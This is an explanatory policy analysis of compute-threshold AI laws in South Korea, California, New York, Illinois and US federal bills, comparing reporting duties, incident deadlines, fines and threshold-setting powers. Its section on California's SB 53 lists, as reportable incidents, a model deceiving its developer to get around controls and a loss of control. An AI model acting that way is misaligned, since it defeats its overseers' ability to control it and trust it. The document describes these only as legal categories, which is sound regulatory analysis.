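The draft notice also applies to a company that substantially modifies someone else's AI so that it meets the three conditions. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 1.5 × 10^25, the total is 1.05 × 10^26. If the model also met the other two conditions, the second company would take on all the duties and the first would have none. Under the EU's one-third test, a modification of this relative size would normally leave neither company responsible.

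BSA objects that the second company would have to assess risks from training it did not do, without access to the original data, design or test results. It wants the ministry to limit that company's duties to the risks of its own changes. This would be fairer to the second company, but nobody would then have to assess the risks of the original training, which accounts for most of the compute.

### What developers must do and when

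Article 32 requires the developer to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life cycle. The developer must also set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the science minister.

The submission is therefore a report on risk management. According to published descriptions, it does not have to include a training schedule, the cluster's location or the number of chips. The descriptions also give no due date. In its comments, BSA reviews each deadline for incident reports and objects that they are too short, but it mentions no deadline for submitting the results.

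Developers also appear to have no duty to notify the ministry before training. The risk work covers development and training as well as release, so a developer that expects to meet the three conditions would have to start that work early, but it could finish the run before the ministry learned of it. The EU's notice comes much earlier, though it contains less about risk.

The incident deadlines in the draft notice are much more precise. A developer would have to file three reports:

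1. that an incident has occurred, within 24 hours of learning of it;
2. its first response, within seven days of the first report;
3. the outcome, within 15 days of the first report, covering the cause, the extent of the damage, the follow-up work and a plan to prevent a repeat.

A developer that learns of an incident at noon on 1 March and reports it at noon on 2 March would have to submit the second report by 9 March and the third by 17 March.

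The draft defines an incident as a failure or similar event that causes a risk to materialise or seriously harms public safety. "Risk" covers possible violations of fundamental rights, which in the Korean constitution include privacy, property and the choice of occupation. BSA argues that companies could end up reporting minor errors, and that the draft doesn't make clear whether the 24 hours start when a company suspects an incident or confirms one. The starting point matters more with such a short deadline, because an investigation can easily take longer than a day.

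### Small fines and a year without most of them

The maximum fine under the act is 30 million won, or about $22,500. IAPP lists three grounds for it: failing to notify users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a required representative, and disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. Failing to submit safety results is not on the list, so the minister would apparently have to order the company to comply before imposing a fine. Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act* describes the same sequence, with orders under Article 40 and fines under Article 43.

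The Korean fine is far smaller than the EU's and trivial for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. An order to suspend a service could cost the company far more, but the fine for ignoring that order is just as small.

The government has also announced a grace period of at least one year, until 22 January 2027 or later. During this time it will investigate and fine companies only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선"* (2026). The duties already apply during the grace period.

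### Foreign developers

Most models near the threshold come from outside South Korea. The draft decree applied the act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market, as Baker Botts explains. A foreign provider without a Korean office must appoint a domestic representative if it is large enough. Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act* gives three alternative tests from the draft:

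- total annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $750 million);
- annual revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (about $7.5 million);
- an average of 1 million daily users in South Korea over three months.

The representative deals with the government on the company's behalf, according to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation of the act with a short introduction. This presumably includes submitting the safety results. A foreign developer that meets none of these tests could still have duties under Article 32, but the ministry would have nobody in the country to contact about them. A larger developer that refuses to appoint a representative risks the same fine of 30 million won.

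### No covered model, according to the ministry

Two days before the act took effect, Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's head of AI policy, told reporters that no AI in South Korea or abroad met the criteria for the safety duties. He described the duties as a precaution against much more powerful future systems, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026).

Vice minister Ryu Je-myung wrote that "superintelligent" AI with about 10^26 operations did not yet exist, and that even the leading global developers had not reached that level, as reported in ZDNet Korea's *글로벌진출 위해 AI신뢰 갖춰야...정부, 기업 지원하겠다* (2026). If he meant that no model had used that much compute, he was wrong, because the first such model had come out about a year earlier. He may have meant that those models were not superintelligent, but the decree's published conditions don't require superintelligence.

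Kim's statement could still be correct if every model above 10^26 failed one of the other conditions. The ministry could hardly argue that the leading models don't use state-of-the-art technology, so it probably relied on the third condition, serious and widespread risk. It doesn't appear to have explained this.

That position became harder to defend during 2026. In July, President Lee Jae-myung and science minister Bae Kyung-hoon discussed how to prepare for the "shock" of Anthropic's Mythos, according to OhmyNews' *배경훈 "GPU 1만 장 지원하면 우리도 '미토스급' AI 만든다"*. Their concern makes Mythos seem a good candidate for the third condition, provided that its training compute is high enough and the act applies to Anthropic. Even so, the ministry does not appear to have named any model as covered.

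### Who controls the number

| What the rule decides | Instrument | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute as a criterion, the safety duties and the maximum fine | Act | The National Assembly |
| The figure of 10^26 and the two other conditions | Presidential decree | The president, after the cabinet deliberates |
| What counts as training compute, and the incident deadlines | Notice, still a draft in August 2026 | The science minister |

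The September 2025 draft decree left the two extra conditions to a ministerial notice, according to Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. They later moved into the decree itself, according to BSA's description, so the minister can no longer change them alone.

Before a change to the threshold reaches the cabinet, the ministry publishes a draft and takes comments. The formal comment period on the original decree opened on 12 November 2025 and ran for 40 days, and the decree took effect 71 days after it opened. The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) reports that the ministry published amendments on 21 May 2026 that were intended to take effect on 21 July. These dealt with other subjects, such as people who have difficulty using AI, but their timetable suggests that the government could also change the threshold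 in about two months.

The executive can change the threshold without outside approval, and unlike in the EU, the legislature cannot veto the change. The National Assembly can tell the government that a decree departs from the act, but this doesn't cancel the decree. Courts can refuse to apply a decree that exceeds the act, but a higher threshold would be hard to challenge on that ground if the act sets no limits on it.

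The Assembly can still amend the act, and it has done so quickly. The Korea Legislation Research Institute lists two amending acts from before the framework act took effect. The Assembly passed the second on 30 December 2025, and parts of it were in force 23 days later. Drafting and negotiation take time before a vote, but this record weakens the claim that only a decree can keep up with the technology.

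More changes may follow. Members introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One, from Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. The European Commission has a similar power to designate models below the EU threshold. A study group the ministry set up in March 2026 is also expected to consider whether compute is still a suitable criterion.

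### For and against leaving the number to the government

The ministry argues that AI develops too fast for fixed rules. Kim Kyung-man said the ministry would keep reviewing and improving the system as it enforced the act. A decree also lets the government correct a number without reopening the rest of the act. This is useful because the nine bills cover subjects ranging from labels on AI-generated content to the management of workers. The government could also lower the threshold by decree if developers learnt to build dangerous models with less compute.

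As with any threshold the executive controls, a government could make the duty ineffective by raising the number to, say, 10^28. The ministry has some reason to favour a high threshold, because it both promotes and regulates the AI industry. Ryu promised that South Korea would not apply regulation before other countries did.

The ministry may soon help pay for a Korean model near the reporting threshold, on which it also advises. Bae said in July that the companies in the national programme to build large models were each receiving 753 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and that South Korea could match Mythos with about 10,000. If each chip has a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% utilisation, 753 chips would need more than four and a half years to perform 10^26 operations, while 10,000 would need about 129 days.

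So far the government has not raised the threshold, and critics object to other aspects of the scheme. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025) reports that civil society groups called the regulation in the draft decree "virtually non-existent", partly because they considered the scope of the safety duties too narrow. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) calls compute thresholds blunt and recommends that the government judge how AI performs instead of requiring reports on companies' procedures.

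The civil society groups have the stronger argument on Article 32, since a duty that applies to no known model is hardly a burden yet. The Assembly could guard against a higher threshold by writing a maximum into the act and letting the government choose any figure below it. The ministry could still decide that a model above the threshold poses too little risk to be covered.

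## State statutes in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each set a threshold of 10^26 operations in statute, so officials cannot change it on their own. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and the New York and Illinois acts take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws use compute to determine which developers they cover, but they mostly require those developers to publish documents and report serious incidents.

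### SB 1047 and the veto

California's first attempt went further. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered a model in either of two cases:

- its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing;
- a developer fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

Performing 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second at 40% utilisation. This would cost $100 million at about $1.44 per chip-hour, so a model trained with just over 10^26 operations could have fallen outside the bill once prices fell below that rate.

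The bill would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to write a safety protocol, build in a way to shut the model down completely, and send the attorney general a redacted copy of the protocol. The attorney general would therefore have received the redacted protocol before a developer's first covered run began, although the bill did not require a training notice as such. The bill also placed duties on cloud providers and auditors, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS counts the shutdown requirement among the bill's most controversial parts, and none of the later state bills it examined contains one.

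Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a system and applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions, whether or not the model made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities develop, though he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe.

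Newsom's objection about small models applies to any compute threshold, yet exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. The two decisions are easier to reconcile if he was weighing the burden on developers. Both bills miss the same small models, but SB 1047 would have burdened the developer of a harmless large model far more. In an analysis, the California State Assembly calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and traces it to the expert working group that Newsom convened after the veto.

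### Who is a frontier developer in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, or has started to, and who has used or intends to use enough compute to pass 10^26 operations. A company that starts a run on 1 March 2027 and intends to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from that day, even if the running total will not pass the threshold for months. A company that has only planned the run is not yet a frontier developer, though under the EU's AI Act the plan itself can trigger the duty to notify.

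SB 53's compute count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that the developer makes. Pre-training with 7 × 10^25 operations followed by 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning gives 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal had not settled whether this later training counts. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, failed experiments or a margin of error, which the European Commission's guidelines cover. It has no lower threshold for biological models. It covers only general-purpose models trained on broad data, so a large model trained only on genetic sequences would probably fall outside it.

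It is harder to say whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's large model is covered. The compute count includes the original training run, so the modified model is above 10^26 operations even if the fine-tuning took very little compute. But California defines a frontier developer as one that has used, or intends to use, that much compute, and the fine-tuning company has not. New York's definition is the same. Illinois's definition omits the words about use and intention, which makes it harder for the company to argue that it is exempt there. SB 1047 set a clear threshold for fine-tuning, at 3 × 10^25 operations.

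Most of the heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. This test replaced SB 1047's test of training cost. Revenue is easier to check, but it describes the company rather than the model. A start-up that has raised $2 billion and has $100 million in annual revenue can train one of the world's largest models and still have only the basic duties. Because the test uses the preceding year's revenue, a company whose revenue jumps from $300 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer only on 1 January 2028.

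### What developers must publish and report

| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | Recipient | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report on a model's intended uses, restrictions, languages and release date | Every frontier developer | The public | By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large frontier developers | The public, in the same report | The same |
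| Framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | The public | Continuous, with a yearly review and 30 days to publish material changes |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Every frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Warning of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every frontier developer | The police or another suitable authority | Within 24 hours of discovery |
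| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |

The state is most likely to learn about a model before its release through the last duty, because a developer may use the model internally for months first. But the summary need not include the model's training compute, and developers don't assess internal use of a model that nobody uses yet.

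"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

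The California Legislature drew the list of reportable incidents tightly. It covers:

- tampering with a model's weights, or their theft, if it results in death or injury;
- actual harm from a catastrophic risk;
- a loss of control that causes death or injury;
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

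Only the clause on deception reliably applies before any harm has occurred. If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a frontier model and nobody has yet been harmed, the developer therefore has no clear duty to report the theft. The government might most want to know at that stage, while it could still limit the consequences.

A large frontier developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue, far below the EU's maximum fine. Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine if they fail to, because its penalty clause covers only large developers.

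Employees are another possible source of information. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Illinois has similar protection, but CSIS found none in the RAISE Act.

### New York's two versions

New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. The June version resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes a threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, with a second tier for smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs at a cost of more than $5 million. Before releasing a model, developers would have had to test whether it created an "unreasonable risk" of critical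 harm.

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act only after the legislature had agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the act's text with one close to that of California's law.

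New York dropped its second tier, which covered models trained on the outputs of larger ones. A developer can now train a capable small model this way and have no obligations to New York for it unless the model's own training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. The European Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but none of the three states has given an official a similar power.

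### Registration

Unlike California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to register. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the program's costs. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts. For a private company, the owners include anyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or has held one in the past five years. Companies renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the information changes materially.

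Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that New York's registration portal opened on 10 November 2026 and that companies have until 1 January 2027 to register. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new unit of the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the portal. A research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

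The number of registered companies is not public. DIGIT must publish a list of those that have filed, but it does not appear to have done so in the portal's first weeks. Press reports name OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that will have to register, though Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that neither the law nor the state's announcement names any. A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that do not register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The statute allows DIGIT to fine a company $1,000 for each day without a statement, after notice and a hearing. A company that filed no statement for a year would owe $365,000 plus its unpaid share of the costs, which is unlikely to deter a firm of this size. Public embarrassment may be a stronger incentive, since anyone will be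 able to see which companies are missing from the list.

### Incident deadlines and audits

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| State office | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general |
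| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |

The 72 hours start at slightly different points in New York and Illinois. Suppose a developer learns facts at noon on 1 March 2027 that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and confirms the incident at noon on 5 March. In Illinois its report is due by noon on 4 March. New York's text allows 72 hours from a determination "or" from learning such facts, so a developer could argue for 8 March, although 4 March is the safer reading. In California the report is due by 16 March if the developer "discovered" the incident on 1 March, and by 20 March if it discovered it on 5 March. Most large developers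 offer their models in all three states, so they will probably work to the shortest deadline.

All developers of frontier models must file these incident reports, including those with revenue below $500 million. The Paypers describes the RAISE Act as a law for companies above that figure, which is true of the registration and framework requirements but not of incident reporting. As in California, the fines for a missed report apply only to large developers.

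Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), which calls it the first state law to require independent audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the date as 7 July, but JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that he signed on a Monday, and 6 July was a Monday.

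Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

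This kind of audit checks whether the company follows its own framework and publishes what it should. It does not establish whether a model is safe, and the clause does not cover the separate section on incident reports. The law firm Akerman compares the scheme to securities law, under which the state requires disclosure and leaves investors to judge. Akerman notes that without an audit, California and New York have no clear way to verify that a developer keeps the commitments in its framework. Lawmakers in both states considered an audit requirement but removed it, in New York after fierce opposition, according to CSIS.

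### No notice of a training run

None of the three statutes requires a developer to tell the state about a training run. Registration comes closest, because New York and Illinois forbid a large frontier developer to "develop" a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts its first run above the threshold, so one that meets the revenue test and trains in New York must register by that day. The statement describes the company and its owners, but need not mention the model, the number of chips or the schedule. A registered company can start another run without sending the state anything.

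A developer that trains its models in Texas may not have to register in New York until it first offers one there, possibly months after training has ended. California has no register, so its Office of Emergency Services could go years without hearing from a small frontier developer that has no incidents.

DIGIT may be able to ask for more information. Under the New York State Senate text, the disclosure statement must contain all the information the office requires, and another clause lets DIGIT make rules and consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. A rule requiring planned compute and a start date would fit that wording. A developer could argue that the clause's examples concern incidents and frameworks, and that the legislature would have mentioned training runs if it had wanted notice of them. The Illinois agency can also decide what its disclosure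 form asks for, but it has no comparable general power to require additional reports.

### Changing the threshold

Each statute defines a frontier model using the 10^26 figure, so changing the figure takes a new law. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider federal and international thresholds, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether an outsider could verify this. It then sends recommendations to the legislature, which does not have to adopt them. If the legislature passed an ordinary bill in its 2027 session based on the first review, the change would take effect on 1 January 2028.

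SB 1047's compute thresholds would have been easier to adjust than SB 53's, because a state agency would have set them by regulation from 2027. SB 53 leaves that decision to the legislature. The legislature also dropped a clause on smaller developers that involved the attorney general. It wrote instead that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that this might call for further legislation.

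New York's DIGIT can recommend changes in its annual reports from January 2028, and the Illinois agency can do so from January 2029. DIGIT probably cannot change the threshold by rule, since a rule that implements a statute cannot rewrite the statute's definitions. New York replaced the whole RAISE Act, including its cost tests, 98 days after Hochul signed it. Hochul and the legislature had settled the main changes in advance, so the next revision could take much longer.

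### The federal order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, including any that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard could override duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

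Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Newsom had already called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The same text has spread to New York and Illinois, which supports his description and weakens the complaint that developers face a patchwork of unrelated rules.

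The states' strongest legal argument is that an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The task force must persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. A conflict is hard to show while the federal scheme for frontier models is voluntary, because a developer can share a model with federal testers and still send incident reports to California. The Federal Communications Commission would need statutory authority over AI models, and its statutes were written for telephone, broadcasting and similar services. Congress could override the state laws, as some federal bills propose.

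Another argument against the statutes is that one state may not regulate commerce across the whole country. The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, when it upheld a California rule on pork that mostly affected farmers elsewhere. The Court held that effects outside the state were not enough to invalidate a law that treated local and outside producers alike. The three AI statutes also apply equally to developers from any state, and New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

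Lawmakers also left room for federal rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The second exception could become important if the federal government writes reporting terms into its own agreements with developers. All three states also provide for a developer to meet its incident duty by following an equivalent federal standard, once the state has designated one:

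- California does not require that standard to include any report to the state.
- New York wants a copy of each federal incident report at the same time.
- Illinois can designate a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits.

### Compelled disclosure and the First Amendment

A developer could also argue that the state is forcing it to speak, which the First Amendment limits. Under *Zauderer* (1985), courts usually accept a duty to disclose uncontroversial facts about a company's products or services if it is reasonable and not too burdensome. If a court instead treats the disclosure as opinion on a contested subject, the state needs a much stronger justification.

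Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California favour developers. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess in writing whether their services might expose children to harmful content. It treated the reports as compelled speech even though they went only to the state, on request. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it found that social media companies were likely to succeed in challenging a requirement to report to the state how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In December 2025, xAI challenged another California law under the First Amendment. That law requires developers to publish documentation about their training data.

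Confidentiality alone would therefore not be enough to uphold the quarterly summary requirement. California has a stronger argument based on what the summaries cover. In both 2024 cases the companies had to give opinions about lawful expression by other people, whereas SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a product. Developers write their own frameworks and may redact trade secrets and security details. As Akerman says of the Illinois law, the state does not get to decide which models or outputs are good or bad. A developer can still argue that "catastrophic risk" is a disputed prediction and not a plain fact.

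Incident reports seem the least likely part of these laws to be struck down, because they resemble the accident reports that other industries file, with a date, the reason the event qualifies and a short description. Risk assessments are more vulnerable because they require judgement. A court could strike down the assessments and leave the incident reports in place, since the California and New York acts both provide that the remaining duties survive if one part is invalid. The appeals court's decisions do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, so the same duty could be struck down in one state and upheld in another.

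## Bills in Congress to create a federal reporting duty

Congress could replace the three state schemes with a single federal one, but by early December 2026 it had not passed a law requiring frontier developers to report to the government. Two House members introduced the most detailed proposal, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. An earlier Senate bill would have given the government more power over new models.

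### The Senate bill of 2024

On 19 December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, and a bipartisan group of four colleagues introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and large data centres, using the same thresholds as President Biden's executive order, which was still in force.

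The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Within a year, the office would have had to set up procedures under which developers would report on red-team testing and cybersecurity, large data centres on their facilities, and chip sellers and cloud providers on their checks of foreign customers.

Developers would also have needed to test each covered model before release and send the office the results. The office would then have had up to 90 days to review the model, and could have forbidden its release if the developer had not done enough to address chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Order 14110's reporting section granted no such power.

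The bill covered a model only if it was "accessible to users in the United States". Read literally, this excluded models still in training, even though the bill counted anyone taking steps to start a training run as a developer. The bill also dropped the order's lower threshold for biological models. Only Congress could have changed the 10^26 figure, although the Secretary of Commerce was to recommend changes to the definition at least every two years.

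S. 5616 did not advance beyond the Senate Commerce Committee, mainly because it was introduced only 15 days before that Congress ended and all unfinished bills lapsed. Romney, its main sponsor, retired from the Senate the day that Congress ended. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Order 14110, the executive policy on which the bill was modeled.

### From a discussion draft to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Its provisions on frontier AI covered transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verifiers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft would also have blocked some state laws for three years.

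*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft ran to 269 pages and would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors therefore split it up, and the rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

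### Who the bill would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. As in California, the count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications by the developer.

The bill then adds duties in tiers, based on a company's revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months:

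| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test | Transparency report for each new model, incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | The above, plus registration, a published risk framework, a yearly audit and quarterly summaries on internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The above, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

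Under the federal bill, a company has to meet both financial tests to enter a tier. The states test only revenue, so a start-up with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would avoid their heavier duties but count as a large developer under the federal bill. But a lab that had spent $5 billion and had no revenue would stay in the bill's lowest tier.

### What developers would report

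All frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. They would have 72 hours to report after forming a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, as under Illinois law, and 24 hours to warn law enforcement of an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as under California law.

The list of reportable incidents is broader than California's. It includes unauthorised access to a model's weights and any loss of control, even if nobody is harmed. A developer would therefore have to report a theft of weights to the government within three days of discovering it.

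A developer that redacts a transparency report or framework before publishing it would have to send the Under Secretary the full version. A developer could delay publishing a transparency report while it offers a model under confidentiality for security reasons, but it would have to send the report to the Under Secretary by the time that limited release begins.

Large frontier developers would register each year and give much the same details as New York requires. The fine for operating without a current statement would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. Other breaches of the reporting section would carry fines of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, so a report 30 days late could cost up to $30 million. Unlike the state fines, these would also apply to the smallest frontier developers.

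Like the state laws, the bill does not require notice of a training run, either in the disclosure statement or in the quarterly summary.

### Licensed verifiers

The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would assess whether the developer's safeguards make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, including the risks of internal use. It would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, it would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.

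The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it plans to correct any problems. The verifier would then have seven days to say whether the plan is adequate, and the developer would send this opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original report. A verifier with this much access would probably learn about the next large run, but the bill requires it to tell the government only if the run is relevant to its assessment.

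Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law. This depends on there being enough verifiers. The duty to hire one begins only a year after the Under Secretary first licenses a verifier with the capacity to take clients.

### Emergency orders of 45 and 90 days

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination and last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, though the Secretary could renew it on a new finding.

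Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, and if it does so on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in force. The provisional order lapses on 15 April, so the Secretary may have only five days after the decision to issue a final order. A final order issued on 12 April would lapse on 11 July.

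Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except to hear constitutional claims. Violations would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would carry up to ten years in prison.

The same section would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It might have prevented the June 2026 export directive against Anthropic, though Commerce could have argued that it had issued the directive on other grounds.

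The Secretary could stop a training run by emergency order but would not routinely know that one was planned. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

### A threshold that officials could only raise

Section 3(f) allows the Under Secretary to "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not to lower them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also mentions only increases, so the restriction appears deliberate.

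The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. Any change would go through public comment and could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication of the final rule.

The Under Secretary can move the threshold in only one direction, but the criteria for setting it could justify moving it either way. The Under Secretary must choose the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. The threshold may need to rise if cheaper hardware brings harmless models above 10^26 operations, or fall if better algorithms produce dangerous models with less compute.

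Suppose that in 2029 a company discovers a training method that produces a model highly skilled at designing pathogens with only 3 × 10^25 operations. The consequences under the bill would be:

1. The model is below 10^26 operations, so the company owes no transparency report or incident report for it.
2. The Secretary cannot issue an emergency order against it, because those orders apply only to frontier models.
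3. The Under Secretary cannot lower the threshold to 3 × 10^25, however strong the evidence.
4. Only Congress can bring the model under the law, by amending it.

The same model would exceed the EU's threshold, so the company would have to notify the European Commission if it planned to offer the model in the EU. The Commission can also raise or lower its threshold. The US government could use other powers against the model, such as export controls, but not the FRONTIER Act.

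There are two partial exceptions. If the company made the model by modifying one of its own frontier models, the original training would count towards the total. An emergency order against a larger model would normally extend to later models trained substantially on its outputs. Neither exception would cover a model trained from scratch by a new method.

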